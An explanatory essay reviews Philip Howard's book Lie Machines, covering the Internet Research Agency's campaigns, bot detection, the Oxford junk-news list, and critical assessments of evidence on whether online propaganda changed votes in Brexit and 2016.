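# Philip Howard's Lie Machines and the Oxford account of AI-driven propaganda

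## What Howard means by a lie machine

*Lie Machines*, published by Yale University Press in May 2020, is a book about organised political lying on social media. Its author, Philip N. Howard, is a Canadian sociologist and Professor of Internet Studies at the University of Oxford, and he directed the Oxford Internet Institute when the book came out. The book brings together what his team at the institute had learned about computational propaganda. The team's project report *Computational Propaganda*, on the European Union's research results database CORDIS, defines the term as the deliberate spreading of manipulative and misleading messages over social media using algorithms, automation and big data analytics. Howard argues that such messages come from systems with identifiable parts, which governments and citizens could therefore take apart, and he predicts that artificial intelligence will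 make these systems more convincing.

### Howard and the Oxford programme

In *Mașinăria de minciuni*, the Romanian edition of *Lie Machines*, Howard (2023) presents the book as the latest in a series. *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen* (2006) described how American campaigns used the internet to manipulate voters. *The Digital Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* was more hopeful, and described activists using information technology against authoritarian governments. *Pax Technica* (2015) examined the internet of things, meaning the cars, fridges and other connected objects that record what their owners do, and the political inferences others could draw from those records.

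Howard warned about bots in a January 2014 article for Reuters, which the Oxford Internet Institute excerpted as *Let's Make Candidates Pledge Not to Use Bots* (2014). He described bots as "chunks of computer code that generate messages and replicate themselves", though the word now usually means a social media account run wholly or partly by software. He wrote that governments in Azerbaijan, Russia and Venezuela already used bots, and that a fifth of the Twitter followers of Canada's leading politicians were bots. In the preface to *Lie Machines*, he recalls concluding that it was only a matter of time before parties in democracies used bots against each other and against voters.

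Howard also writes that he had expected election authorities, civil servants and courts to keep the communication techniques of dictatorships out of democracies, and that he was surprised by how much mainstream politicians adopted them.

DemTech, the research programme behind the book, gives two different start dates on its website. Its home page, *Programme On Democracy & Technology*, dates the work from 2012, while its *Funding Partners* page dates the team's start, as the Computational Propaganda Project, to January 2016. The largest grant was €1,980,112 from the European Research Council for 2015 to 2020, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Computational Propaganda*. Among foundations, Luminate, formerly the Omidyar Network, gave about $1.03 million, the Ford Foundation $1.1 million in three grants, and the Hewlett Foundation $750,000. Microsoft donated $210,000. Around 2021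 the team renamed itself the Programme on Democracy and Technology because it wanted to study surveillance and social inequality as well as propaganda.

It appears to have wound down since. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Democracy and Technology* gives August 2025 as the project's end. In August 2026 the institute still named Howard as director, but fourteen of the twenty people on the programme's page had "former" in their titles. Howard also helped found, and is president of, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body in Switzerland that assesses threats to public information.

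### The definition

In *Lie Machines* (2020), Howard defines a lie machine as "a system of people and technologies" that together "distribute false messages in the service of a political agenda". A 2021 review in Bangladesh's *BIISS Journal* quotes a looser wording, in which "social and technical mechanisms" use an untrue claim to serve a political ideology. Both definitions require a system, some false output, and a political end that the falsehood serves. Neither requires the system to persuade anyone.

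Howard's list of a lie machine's "components" mixes what it consists of with what it does. It consists of people, organisations, data and software. The people include paid staff, volunteers and the programmers who run networks of automated accounts, but Howard regards ordinary citizens who pass false stories on to friends and family by mistake as the most important. The organisations are parties, government agencies, consultancies and the platform companies. The data are records of what people buy, read and post, and the software is the platforms' algorithms and any bots the operators add.

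In a lie machine, a candidate, a party or an agency of an authoritarian government usually produces the lie. The algorithms of Facebook, Twitter and similar platforms distribute it. Consultants and lobbyists market it, earning money by amplifying it and putting it before a receptive audience. Howard gives each of these jobs a chapter and a typical instrument. He pairs production with troll armies, which are organised and usually paid teams that manipulate discussion on social media. He pairs distribution with bots, and marketing with junk news, the Oxford team's label for sensational, extremist, conspiratorial or severely biased political content presented as news. These pairings are a simplification, since troll armies also spread the messages they write.

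Howard calls a lie machine a sociotechnical system, meaning that neither the people nor the technology would explain the result alone. He says people make and consume the lies, while algorithms, data sets and information infrastructure determine what impact the lies have. The definition also has a practical motive, since it allows both social and technical remedies. But "determine" is a strong word, and no definition can support it, because whether distribution over a platform changes what anyone believes has to be measured.

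### What the term excludes

Howard writes that a lie machine is not public relations and is more than campaign messaging. He does not make the other distinctions one by one, but most of them follow from the three conditions.

Propaganda can be true, and for most of its history it involved no personal data or automated accounts. A wartime poster urging people to buy government bonds is propaganda even if nothing in it is false.

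Someone who shares a false rumour in good faith is making an honest mistake, not lying, but may still be helping a lie machine spread it. Whether the post is part of a lie machine depends on whether anyone organised or exploited the rumour for a political agenda, not on the intentions of the person sharing it.

In his *Washington Post* review of the book, Aziz Huq (2020), who teaches law at the University of Chicago, contrasts computational propaganda with retail. Amazon tries to guess what customers want, whereas propagandists exploit people's fears to change what they believe and how they vote. This contrast seems to understate how manipulative companies can be, since Huq's own review describes how tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to seed doubt about medical research. Falsehood and a political purpose better distinguish a lie machine from advertising. A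 shoe advertisement on Facebook can use the same targeting tools and have neither.

A lone liar lacks the system that makes a lie machine. The distinction is somewhat blurry, because Facebook's algorithm distributes lies for free for anyone who posts them there. But a lone liar still lacks the staff and paid marketing that let a campaign test, refine and repeat a lie.

### A dating app and a true statistic

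In the two days before the UK general election of June 2017, a chatbot talked politics with thousands of people aged 18 to 25 on the dating app Tinder. Yara Rodrigues Fowler and Charlotte Goodman designed it with two software engineers to help oust the Conservative government. Democracy Chronicles quotes their account in the *New York Times*, which reports more than 30,000 messages. *Tinder nightmares*, Robert Gorwa's 2017 post for the Oxford programme, puts the number at 30,000 to 40,000 and adds that Labour won Dudley North, one of the targeted seats, by 22 votes. The narrow margin is not evidence that the bot changed any votes.

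The Tinder election bot used profiles that volunteers had "donated", in the words of i-D's *there was a tinder election bot fanning the fire*. According to Global Dating Insights' *Campaigners Built a Tinder Chatbot to Persuade Young People in Swing Seats*, 150 people lent their accounts. The bot ran each one for two hours, moved its location to a swing constituency and sent automated messages urging a tactical vote for Labour. The publicity for *Lie Machines* mentions campaigners who "create fake dating profiles". If that refers to this episode, it is wrong, because the profiles belonged to real people who had volunteered them. The locations were false, and so was the impression that a person was typing, but neither is a political claim. The appeal to vote tactically could not itself be true or false.

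On a strict reading of the definition, then, the Tinder bot is a marginal case at best. It had people, software, data about age and place, and a political agenda. It also deceived, but about who was speaking and from where. Claudia Flores-Saviaga's review of *Lie Machines* suggests that Howard uses the example for a more modest purpose, to show how technically skilled people can organise themselves through an app's features and influence politics. The example plainly does show this. *The Ethics Of Political Bots*, a philosophy paper, offers terms for such cases, roughly separating malicious, personal and "saintly" uses of political bots, and criticises most of the literature for attending to only one sort. Howard and his co-authors concede something similar in an abstract on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Philip Howard* page, where they write that not all political algorithms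 serve manipulation and social control.

The other hard case contains no false statements. Suppose a campaign posts one real crime by an immigrant every day and nothing else, and readers conclude that immigrants commit most of the crime in their country when the full statistics show otherwise. Howard would count this as a political lie, because he includes half-truths, distortions and omissions in that category. He also describes lie machines as building theories on a few facts and leading people to an absurd conclusion that accurate information would easily undermine.

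Now suppose that the campaign posts only its opponent's broken promises, and that the opponent really has broken most of them. The selection is just as one-sided, but the full record supports the conclusion, so this is ordinary electioneering. Howard does not put it in these terms, but we can test a message by asking whether fuller, accurate information would overturn the conclusion its audience is meant to draw. But his broad family of political lies also includes content that promotes unjustified scepticism or negative emotion, and messages that induce anxiety or an aversion to dialogue. Some of that material implies no conclusion that anyone could check, so his category no longer requires falsehood.

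### The evidence in outline

The book's firmest evidence came through the US Senate and concerns the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. Albana Dwonch (2020), reviewing *Lie Machines* for the *International Journal of Communication*, explains that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Google gave data on the IRA to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee passed the data to Howard's team, which analysed the company's activity on several platforms from 2013 to 2018. Dwonch points out that researchers seldom get such data because private companies own it.

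Howard also uses polling data, internet postings, and interviews with journalists, bot writers and political consultants. He gives two consultancies, one Polish and one Brazilian, invented names, and says that he merged some observations and anecdotes into archetypes. Ethnographers often do this to protect their sources, but it means that outsiders cannot check these accounts and that a detail in them may not belong to any one firm. The accounts are therefore better evidence of how the trade works than of what a particular company did.

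### Is it new, and is it lying?

Huq doubts how much of this is new. In the *Iliad*, Zeus sends Agamemnon a false dream to lure the Greeks into battle, and in the First World War the US Committee on Public Information gave newspapers occasional falsehoods to build support for the fighting. Huq finds much of Howard's analysis "haunted by a hazy notion" that the new tools are only versions of older propaganda. But he also finds an answer in the book, which is that computational propaganda reaches people individually, plays on their emotions, and often arrives through the friends and family they rely on when forming beliefs.

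Zeus's dream was also intimate and personal, so this answer is incomplete. Howard's preface gives a better one, based on cost and scale. Older large-scale deceptions needed a great deal of money and staff, mostly came from the governments of large states in times of war or crisis, and were hard to repeat. Automation alone did not change that. An early bot on Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web, searched for the word "Turkey" and posted denials of the Armenian genocide, including in conversations about cooking and Thanksgiving. Howard attributes the novelty to cheap production, fast distribution over social networks and a growing industry of marketing agencies, which together let operators keep testing a message and reproduce whatever works.

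Huq also complains that Howard studies the supply of lies and ignores the demand, which the economic answer does not address. Iago, in *Othello*, says that he told Othello only what Othello already found plausible. Dwonch likewise wonders whether lie machines merely reproduce a distrust that people already feel. The concept of a lie machine does not account for what people are already inclined to believe, because it includes the audience only as a target or an unwitting distributor.

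The *BIISS Journal* reviewer finds the word "lie" in the title an oversimplification, because politics is full of grey areas that fact-checkers everywhere struggle with, and most of the book's cases are called propaganda, misinformation or junk news. Howard anticipates this objection in the preface. He says that he will not philosophise about shades of untruth and will use whichever term suits the example, because he cares more about the political economy and technology behind political lies than about their taxonomy. Dwonch welcomes this approach in a debate that focuses heavily on distinguishing kinds of misleading news.

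Howard's loose use of the word "lie" is reasonable for describing the trade, because a consultancy that sells fake accounts works in much the same way whether its clients want fabrications or slanted truths. It causes more trouble for anyone counting lies, because the total depends on where the counter draws the line, and still more for anyone writing laws. Howard hopes his analysis will help identify practices that states should make criminal. A court applying such a law would have to decide whether presenting a true statistic without its context is one of those practices.

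## How lies are produced, distributed and marketed, and Howard's remedies

### Production: the Internet Research Agency

The IRA practised on Russians before it turned to Americans. Howard's main example of its work at home concerns Boris Nemtsov, an opposition politician shot dead in Moscow in 2015. According to Dwonch, the book describes how the IRA trained trolls to spread several conspiracy theories about the murder. In his preface, Howard describes the method as typical of authoritarian governments, which spread conflicting stories about an event so that the public cannot discuss it rationally.

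In 2014, in an early hoax aimed at Americans, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) backed a single false story with a lot of forged evidence. The story was that Islamic State had attacked a chemical plant in Louisiana. According to Howard, the hoaxers doctored images to look like CNN's, put fake pages on Wikipedia and spread the story from false accounts on several platforms.

The detailed figures for the American campaign come from *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, a 2018 report for the Senate committee by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues from the Oxford team and the network analysis company Graphika. They worked from accounts that the platforms had identified as the IRA's.

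| Material | Period | IRA accounts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 2015–2017 | 81 pages | 67,502 posts |
| Instagram posts | 2015–2017 | 133 accounts | 116,205 posts |
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements | 2015–2017 | 76 advertising accounts | 3,393 advertisements |
| Twitter | 2009–2018 | 3,822 accounts | about 8.5 million tweets, mostly in Russian |

Advertising was a small part of this. Howard and colleagues estimate that 2,855 advertisements, each aimed at a single audience, cost about $73,700. The unpaid posts probably reached far more people. Facebook users shared them almost 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million times, and twenty pages received over 99% of the response.

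The report's executive summary mistakenly describes those shares as "over 30 million users", and Huq's review repeats the number as 30 million people. The same report explains that Facebook's data do not show how much of the activity came from unique users, and one person who shared fifty posts would count fifty times. More than half of the shares came in 2017, after the presidential election, so the total is also a poor guide to what voters saw before it.

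The campaign's pages generally built an audience first and used it later. Black Matters US, for example, posed as an activist group with a website and accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube and PayPal. When Facebook closed its page in August 2016, the IRA opened another called "BM" within days and filled it with more positive posts about black identity. It also steered readers towards the website, where Facebook could not remove anything, and used the group's Twitter account to accuse Facebook of "supporting white supremacy".

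Other staff posed as conservatives. Howard and colleagues found that accounts imitating liberals and accounts imitating conservatives sometimes operated from the same internet address. In May 2016, two IRA pages, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, organised opposing protests on the same street. The IRA urged conservatives to support Donald Trump but encouraged African Americans to boycott the election or spend their energy elsewhere.

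Estimates of the company's size differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Huq's review gives 40 to 100 employees and a $10 million budget. Meduza (2018), a Russian news site, cites records of about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month. In its 2018 charges against thirteen Russians, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company employed hundreds of people, and that more than 80 of them worked in its American department, the "translator project", in July 2016. Huq's staff figure therefore fits the American department, while his budget is closer to that of the whole company. In another filing, the Justice Department states that only some of the wider operation's activities were directed at the United States, so the American campaign must have cost less than the full budget.

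Howard writes that China pays two million people to write 448 million messages a year. That is only about four messages a week each, which suggests that most of them do it alongside another job rather than full-time in an office.

### How many countries have troll armies?

Howard's figure of about 70 countries with organised manipulation teams comes from the Oxford programme's yearly inventory. The summary of the 2019 edition, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *The Global Disinformation Order*, lists 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) counted 81 for 2020. They found government agencies involved in 62 of these countries and parties or politicians in 61.

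A country is listed if even one government agency or party manipulates opinion online, so Russia appears alongside countries where one candidate once hired fake supporters. The list also depends heavily on press coverage. The researchers searched news articles for words such as "bot" and "troll", discarded unreliable outlets, wrote country case studies and asked experts to check them. For more than thirty countries, they relied on reporting in English.

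Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that some operations never become public. Their count can still exaggerate growth, because journalists wrote much more about manipulation after 2016 and a country can join the list when a reporter finds an old operation. The 2020 edition also began to count state-funded media as government agencies. The rise from 28 to 81 countries is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but not that it tripled in three years.

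The University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021) made the result sound stronger by reporting that the survey found manipulation in every country it covered. The 81 countries are the ones where the researchers found evidence of manipulation, so the statement would have been true however many countries there were.

### Distribution: drowning out and amplifying

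Bots can attack a hashtag, the label people use to find posts on a subject, by flooding it with irrelevant posts. In an interview with Jackson in *Forum Q&A*, Howard said this happened to the Syria hashtag early in the country's uprising, when few news organisations had reporters in Damascus and outsiders depended on Twitter. Someone filled the hashtag with soap opera stories, football scores and pictures of beaches. Howard said the Assad government was believed to have hired a firm in Bahrain to do it. He dated the episode to 2010, but the uprising began in March 2011.

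Suppose witnesses in Syria post 100 messages an hour under a hashtag, and someone sets up 30 bots that each post there once a minute. The bots add 1,800 messages an hour, so only about one message in nineteen comes from a witness. The hashtag becomes so tedious that readers give up on it, even though the bots have not deleted anything or persuaded anyone.

Bots can also make causes and politicians look more popular than they really are. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) found about twice as much traffic on pro-Trump hashtags as on pro-Clinton ones. A journalist or voter who took this as a measure of public enthusiasm could easily be misled, because one programmer can run many accounts.

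Sorting posts by hashtag can also credit them to the wrong candidate. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), pro-Trump bots took over hashtags such as #ImWithHer, a slogan of Hillary Clinton's supporters, and used them to spread fake news.

Most bots stay at the edge of the network, where hardly anyone listens to them. Howard told Jackson that his team used a measure called the k-core to find the exceptions. A k-core is a group in which every account has links to at least *k* others in it, so an account in a core with a high *k* is among well-connected users. The team found some highly automated accounts that moved from the edge into the centre as humans took an interest in them. The measure is more informative than counting posts, because a thousand messages hardly matter if only other bots see them.

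### Counting bots

Outsiders usually cannot see whether a person or a program wrote a post, so researchers have to guess from the account's behaviour. The Oxford team usually counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on the hashtags under study.

If a retired party activist spent four hours every evening reposting a campaign message every four minutes, she would produce 60 posts a day, and the rule would count her as highly automated. If someone ran 100 bots that each posted 40 times a day, the rule would miss all of them, even though together they would produce 4,000 posts a day.

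In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People* (2017), Howard describes writing to accounts to accuse them of being bots, and says that occasionally a human replies to deny it. His academic work uses the more careful term "highly automated accounts". That is still too strong, because frequent posting does not prove automation. "Very active accounts" would describe what the rule finds. The rule's advantage is that it is simple enough for anyone to check.

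More elaborate methods have not clearly done better. AFCEA, an American military communications association, reports an estimate by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara that 400,000 bots posted roughly a fifth of the tweets about the election in the weeks before the 2016 vote. Bessi and Ferrara used an early version of Botometer, a program that scores accounts on many features at once. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested Botometer on accounts already known to be human or automated. It mistook many humans for bots and missed many bots.

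In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil manually checked accounts that earlier studies had flagged as bots. They found mostly ordinary people and no social bots. Botometer's developers warn against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot.

These two papers criticise Botometer, not Oxford's rule, but both methods share the underlying problem that they lack a reliable list of which accounts are bots. The Syrian case is safer evidence because nobody needs to classify individual accounts to see that beach photographs swamped a hashtag about a war.

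### Marketing: two firms and their data

Howard named his two composite consultancies Imitacja Consulting and Imitação Services, after the Polish and Portuguese words for "imitation", because the firms create profiles that imitate real citizens. He writes that the fieldwork included interviews with staff and experts, visits to several offices and observation of the firms' activities. Dwonch thinks the two cases best illustrate the "click economy", in which hidden companies market junk news and make money from the data and attention it brings in.

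Journalists have named similar businesses. One is Cat@Net, a company in Wrocław where a reporter went undercover for VSquare, a central European investigative site. A source told the journalists that its employees used hundreds of fictitious accounts and worked for Polish public television, and that the firm received a state subsidy for employing disabled people. Nothing connects Cat@Net to Imitacja, but its existence shows that there are businesses of the kind Howard describes.

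Bradshaw and colleagues found private firms spreading propaganda for political actors in 48 countries in 2020, up from nine in 2017. They also found almost $60 million in spending on these firms since 2009, but think the real amount is much higher because they counted only confirmed contracts.

These firms use personal data to decide whom to approach and what to say. Howard describes consultants combining credit card records, census data, party membership lists and social media activity. Someone may tell a pollster that they oppose abortion, for instance, while their card records show that they buy contraceptives. Consultants use such details for microtargeting, which means choosing a political message for a person or small group based on data about them, and for what Howard calls political redlining, which means deciding which people a campaign can ignore. The consultants often treat the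 data as their own property and take it from one client to the next.

The IRA bought this kind of targeting directly from Facebook, which sells access to audiences by auction. Howard and colleagues calculated that an advertisement aimed at people interested in African American politics and culture cost the IRA about 900 roubles on average, compared with almost 6,200 for one aimed at people interested in conservative politics and culture. It therefore bought 841 of the cheap advertisements and 166 of the expensive ones.

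Advertising can also pay for the lies themselves. Nieman Lab (2018) describes a BuzzFeed News investigation that found 29 Facebook pages using the platform's fast-loading article format for completely false stories. At least 24 of them also belonged to Facebook's advertising network, so Facebook earned a share of the revenue. Publishers of such stories need no political client or aim, so some of this business falls outside Howard's definition of a lie machine even though it supplies lie machines with stories.

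### What counts as junk news

The Oxford team classified whole websites, not individual stories, as junk news. Inverse's *Trump Supporters Share the Most “Junk” News on Social Media, Study Says* lists the five criteria as professionalism, style, quality, bias and counterfeit (imitating real news). A site counted as junk if it failed at least three. Signs of bad style included emotional language, misleading headlines and too many capital letters.

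The team's best-known use of the list was a study of 13,477 Twitter users and nearly 48,000 public Facebook pages over the three months before Trump's State of the Union address in January 2018. In the study's online supplement, Kelly, Kollanyi and colleagues (2018) show how they sorted Twitter users into groups such as "Conservative Media", "Democratic Party" and "Local News". One network of Trump supporters circulated more junk news on Twitter than all the other groups combined.

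Erik Wemple, a media critic at the *Washington Post*, objected to the list. As Nieman Lab points out, the list included the conservative magazine *National Review*, the *New York Daily News* and the polling site Rasmussen Reports alongside sites that accused Clinton's campaign chairman of occult rituals. Wemple thought judging sources and then tracking their stories was sensible, but that the study may have "merely caught conservatives sharing conservative journalism".

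Howard defended the list as a whole by saying that anyone in their right mind would call these sites extremist, sensationalist or conspiratorial. His answers about particular sites were weaker. A hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative quotes him telling Wemple that *National Review* probably lost points for "commentary masking as news". He said Mediaite, which covers the media and politics, was probably on the list because the far right used links to its stories as if they were news. The team later wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Coverage* (2018) that it welcomed constructive criticism.

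The answer about Mediaite is the most damaging because it makes the finding partly circular. If a site is listed because the far right shares it, the far right will be found to share much of what is on the list. This need not ruin the study, since the disputed sites were a small minority and few people would defend the rest. Removing every disputed site and counting again would show whether the finding holds. Until someone does that, the result is reasonable evidence about who shared low-quality partisan sites, but headlines that presented it as a finding about "fake news" were wrong.

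### Howard's five reforms

Howard's final chapter proposes five reforms, nearly all aimed at the platforms and the data trade. He wants governments to regulate when and how firms may profit from information about people. This would mainly weaken the marketing of lies, since microtargeting depends on cheap personal data. He also wants platforms to give users easy access to professionally produced political news and to explain the algorithms that choose people's news and advertisements, with regular public audits to check the explanations. Both reforms would weaken the distribution of lies.

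The other two reforms would have platforms supply socially valuable data to libraries, public agencies and civil society groups, and put relevant data in shared repositories. These are the only reforms that would do much about production, though only indirectly, by helping outsiders to find troll armies. No European or American regulator can inspect an office in St Petersburg, but the IRA's accounts were visible in the platforms' records. Much depends on the platforms' cooperation. Howard and colleagues complain that Google gave the Senate investigation images and PDFs of what had evidently been spreadsheets, which made the data much harder to analyse.

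Reviewers preferred Howard's diagnosis to his remedies. Huq notes that Howard's hope of unlocking the "real potential" of social media appears on the second-to-last page, without concrete proposals. Dwonch finds the remedies mostly familiar and broad, and regrets that Howard does not discuss what Germany, Brazil or India had already tried. Claire Wyszynski, in Diplomatic Courier, also finds the remedies less detailed than the diagnosis, but attributes this partly to the number of politicians and companies that profit from the present system.

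The criticism of the book is fair, but some of its ideas were practical enough to become law. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, explain the main factors behind their recommendations and keep a public archive of advertisements. It bans advertising that targets people by profiling their political opinions or other sensitive data, and it lets approved researchers request data that platforms do not publish. These rules cover much of what Howard asked for on audits, data access and targeting. They do not require platforms to promote professional news. Such a requirement would raise the awkward question of who decides what is professional, much as the junk news list did.

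Howard's team once found Twitter the easiest platform to study. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform, now called X, €120 million, partly because its advertising archive was inadequate and it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

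## Influence: whether lie machines change votes

The case for regulating lie machines is stronger if they change how people vote. Howard does not claim that they can convert a whole country. His argument in *Lie Machines* concerns small numbers of people in close contests:

1. Many people see a lie machine's messages.
2. The messages are most common where contests are close.
3. A small share of the people who see them change their vote.
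4. Therefore, a lie machine can decide an outcome.

Howard gives the example of a district split 50–50, where misinformation moves a point or so and makes it 51–49. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so reversing a result takes only slightly more than half as many switchers as the winning margin. If a candidate won by 1,000 votes, 501 switchers could account for it. The argument is therefore plausible as a claim about what could happen, but showing that misinformation did change a result requires a number for each premise.

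Howard also argues that lies do harm even when nobody changes their vote. Enough misinformation about an issue can prevent consensus, cause political deadlock and gradually lead people to distrust democratic institutions.

### Vote Leave's advertisements

Howard's main example is the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, said that Britain spent £350 million a week on the EU and could spend it on the National Health Service instead. According to the Network for Media and Persuasive Communication's *Written evidence (DAD0019)*, the campaign's most widely seen Facebook advertisements included this claim and another that Turkey and four other countries were about to join the EU.

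The £350 million figure left out Britain's rebate, and the UK Statistics Authority called it misleading. Howard notes that nearly half the public believed it just before the vote. But people who already wanted to leave had a reason to believe it, and Vote Leave also put it on the side of a bus, so that level of belief is weak evidence of how many votes Facebook changed.

Vote Leave also tested up to 450 types of advertisement, according to Flores-Saviaga's review. In these A/B tests, a campaign shows different versions to similar groups and keeps whichever performs better. Vote Leave compared the results by gender, region and other measures. But Facebook can record clicks, not votes. If committed Leave supporters click on one version and a smaller number of undecided voters click on another, a campaign that judges by clicks will keep the first, even if the second wins more votes.

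### Howard's evidence to the High Court

The Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave had exceeded its £7 million spending limit by about £450,000, because it had worked jointly with a smaller group called BeLeave. Four British citizens living abroad asked the courts to declare the referendum unlawful. According to the High Court (2018) judgment, their lawyers tried to use a report by Howard as evidence that the overspending had changed the result. In the claimants' press release on ResponseSource, Howard called this "very likely" and estimated that the overspending had converted more than 800,000 voters.

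Howard started with 80 million Facebook users who saw the advertisements during the period of excess spending. He assumed that 10% of them clicked and that 10% of those who clicked changed their vote, which gave him 800,000 changed votes. Leave won by 1,269,501 votes, so 634,751 switchers would have been enough to reverse the result.

Howard's figure of 80 million users is larger than Britain's population. In *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?*, Anthony Masters, a statistical ambassador for the Royal Statistical Society, explains that Howard seems to have added together the users reached each day. If the same eight million people saw advertisements on each of ten days, they would be counted as 80 million. Masters estimates that at most 25.6 million registered voters were on Facebook.

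The table shows how the estimate changes with a smaller audience and lower response rates. The last row uses the rates Masters found in Howard's *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen*, where 1% click, 10% of those who click believe what they read, and 10% of those who believe it act on it.

| Assumptions | Audience | Share who click | Share of clickers who switch | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
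| Howard's evidence | 80 million | 10% | 10% | 800,000 |
| Click rate ten times lower | 80 million | 1% | 10% | 80,000 |
| Audience corrected | 25.6 million | 10% | 10% | 256,000 |
| Audience corrected and click rate ten times lower | 25.6 million | 1% | 10% | 25,600 |
| Audience corrected, with the rates in Howard's earlier book | 25.6 million | 1% | 1% | 2,560 |

Only the first row exceeds 634,751. With the corrected audience, the overspending would have had to switch one in forty of all voters on Facebook from Remain to Leave to change the result.

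Masters also objects to the 10% click rate, since an estimate for British digital advertisements in 2016 was 0.5%. But that is the rate per appearance of an advertisement, not per person. If each appearance had an independent 0.5% chance of a click, someone who saw twenty advertisements would have almost a 10% chance of clicking at least once. So Howard's click rate may be reasonable for people who saw the advertisements many times. But if they did, 80 million is a count of repeated exposures, not people.

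The second 10% is harder to defend. Howard offered no good evidence that a tenth of the people who click on a political advertisement change sides, and many of those who click probably agreed with it already. James Ball, in *We Remainers need to stop trying to convince ourselves*, adds that Howard did not properly separate the effect of the illegal spending from the effect of Vote Leave's other advertising, and that he ignored Remain's advertising.

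The judge, Mr Justice Ouseley, refused to admit the report because it came too late for the government to respond. He added that it would have carried no weight anyway, and said it was "palpable nonsense" to count 80 million Facebook users as voters. He also objected that Howard treated everyone as voting either Leave or Remain, when an advertisement might persuade someone to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, which would change the margin by one vote rather than two. The judge dismissed the case for delay and lack of merit, and the Court of Appeal turned down the claimants' appeal, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Judicial review is not "politics by another means"* (2019) reports.

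The book seems to retain some of this reasoning. According to Wyszynski's review in Diplomatic Courier, Howard writes that at least eight million users saw the messages during the overspending, and that Britain would have stayed in the EU if Remain had received 600,000 more votes. The vote figure is roughly right only if those votes had switched from Leave. If they had come from people who did not vote, Remain would still have lost by almost 670,000.

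### Was junk news concentrated in swing states?

Howard's second premise rests on a study of the 2016 US presidential election. For *Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election*, Howard, Kollanyi and colleagues (2017) collected 22 million tweets with election hashtags from 1 to 11 November. About 7 million came from users whose profiles gave enough information to identify their state. The researchers then looked for links to junk news, WikiLeaks and Russian sources, which they grouped as polarising content.

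They scored each state by dividing its share of the country's polarising links by its share of the country's political tweets and taking the natural logarithm of the result. A score of zero is the national average. A state with 2% of the political tweets and 2.2% of the polarising links would score ln(1.1), or about +0.10.

The sixteen swing states averaged +0.05 and the uncontested states −0.02. The scale is logarithmic, so swing states had about 5% more polarising content than expected and the others about 2% less. The average was higher in swing states, as the abstract says, but the difference is small, and scores varied widely between states. Hillary Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win. Michigan scored +0.05 and Pennsylvania +0.12, but Wisconsin scored −0.16, which means it had about 15% less polarising content than expected. The highest score was in West Virginia,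 where nobody expected a close contest.

The study also measures what people shared, not what they read. A tweet from Pennsylvania may have reached mostly people in California, and a Pennsylvanian who read junk news without sharing it would not appear in the data. Three of the eleven days came after the election, when no tweet could have changed a vote. Even complete data on who saw what would not show whether a campaign had targeted those states or whether people there were more inclined to share such stories.

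A study of the 2020 election, *Swinging in the States* (2023), found a higher concentration of links to untrustworthy sites in tweets about swing states than in tweets about safe ones. This gives some support to Howard's premise, but the study selected tweets that mentioned a state, and someone tweeting about Pennsylvania may not live there.

### Did people who saw the Russian posts change their minds?

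The best direct test of whether propaganda persuades voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), in which Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 campaign. They surveyed the users in April and again shortly before the election, and obtained a measure of how each user voted. They also collected the posts in each user's feed, so they could compare changes in opinion with the number of Internet Research Agency posts that user could have seen.

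About fifteen people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of 4 IRA posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

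Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Compared with no exposure, the actual level of exposure was associated with a decrease of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

They compare the upper end of their estimates with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. But each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so if 0.78% of voters switched, the margin would change by 1.56 points, which is more than enough. However, only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If nobody else changed their vote and Wisconsin was typical, the state's margin would have changed by about 0.33 points, which is too small to have decided the result. So their conclusion still holds,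 though not for quite the reason they give.

The results on opinions are less precise. For all but one of the attitude measures, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They cite field experiments in which targeted advertisements about immigration and LGBTQ issues shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed an effect almost twenty times as large as the effect of those advertisements. It also covers only Twitter, and the people who saw more IRA posts may have differed from those who saw fewer in ways the researchers did not measure.

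Field experiments avoid that last problem by randomly choosing who receives a campaign's message. Eady and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results on targeted campaign advertising. It estimated an effect of 0.7 percentage points on vote choice, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ball cites a review of 49 studies that found no effect of political advertising.

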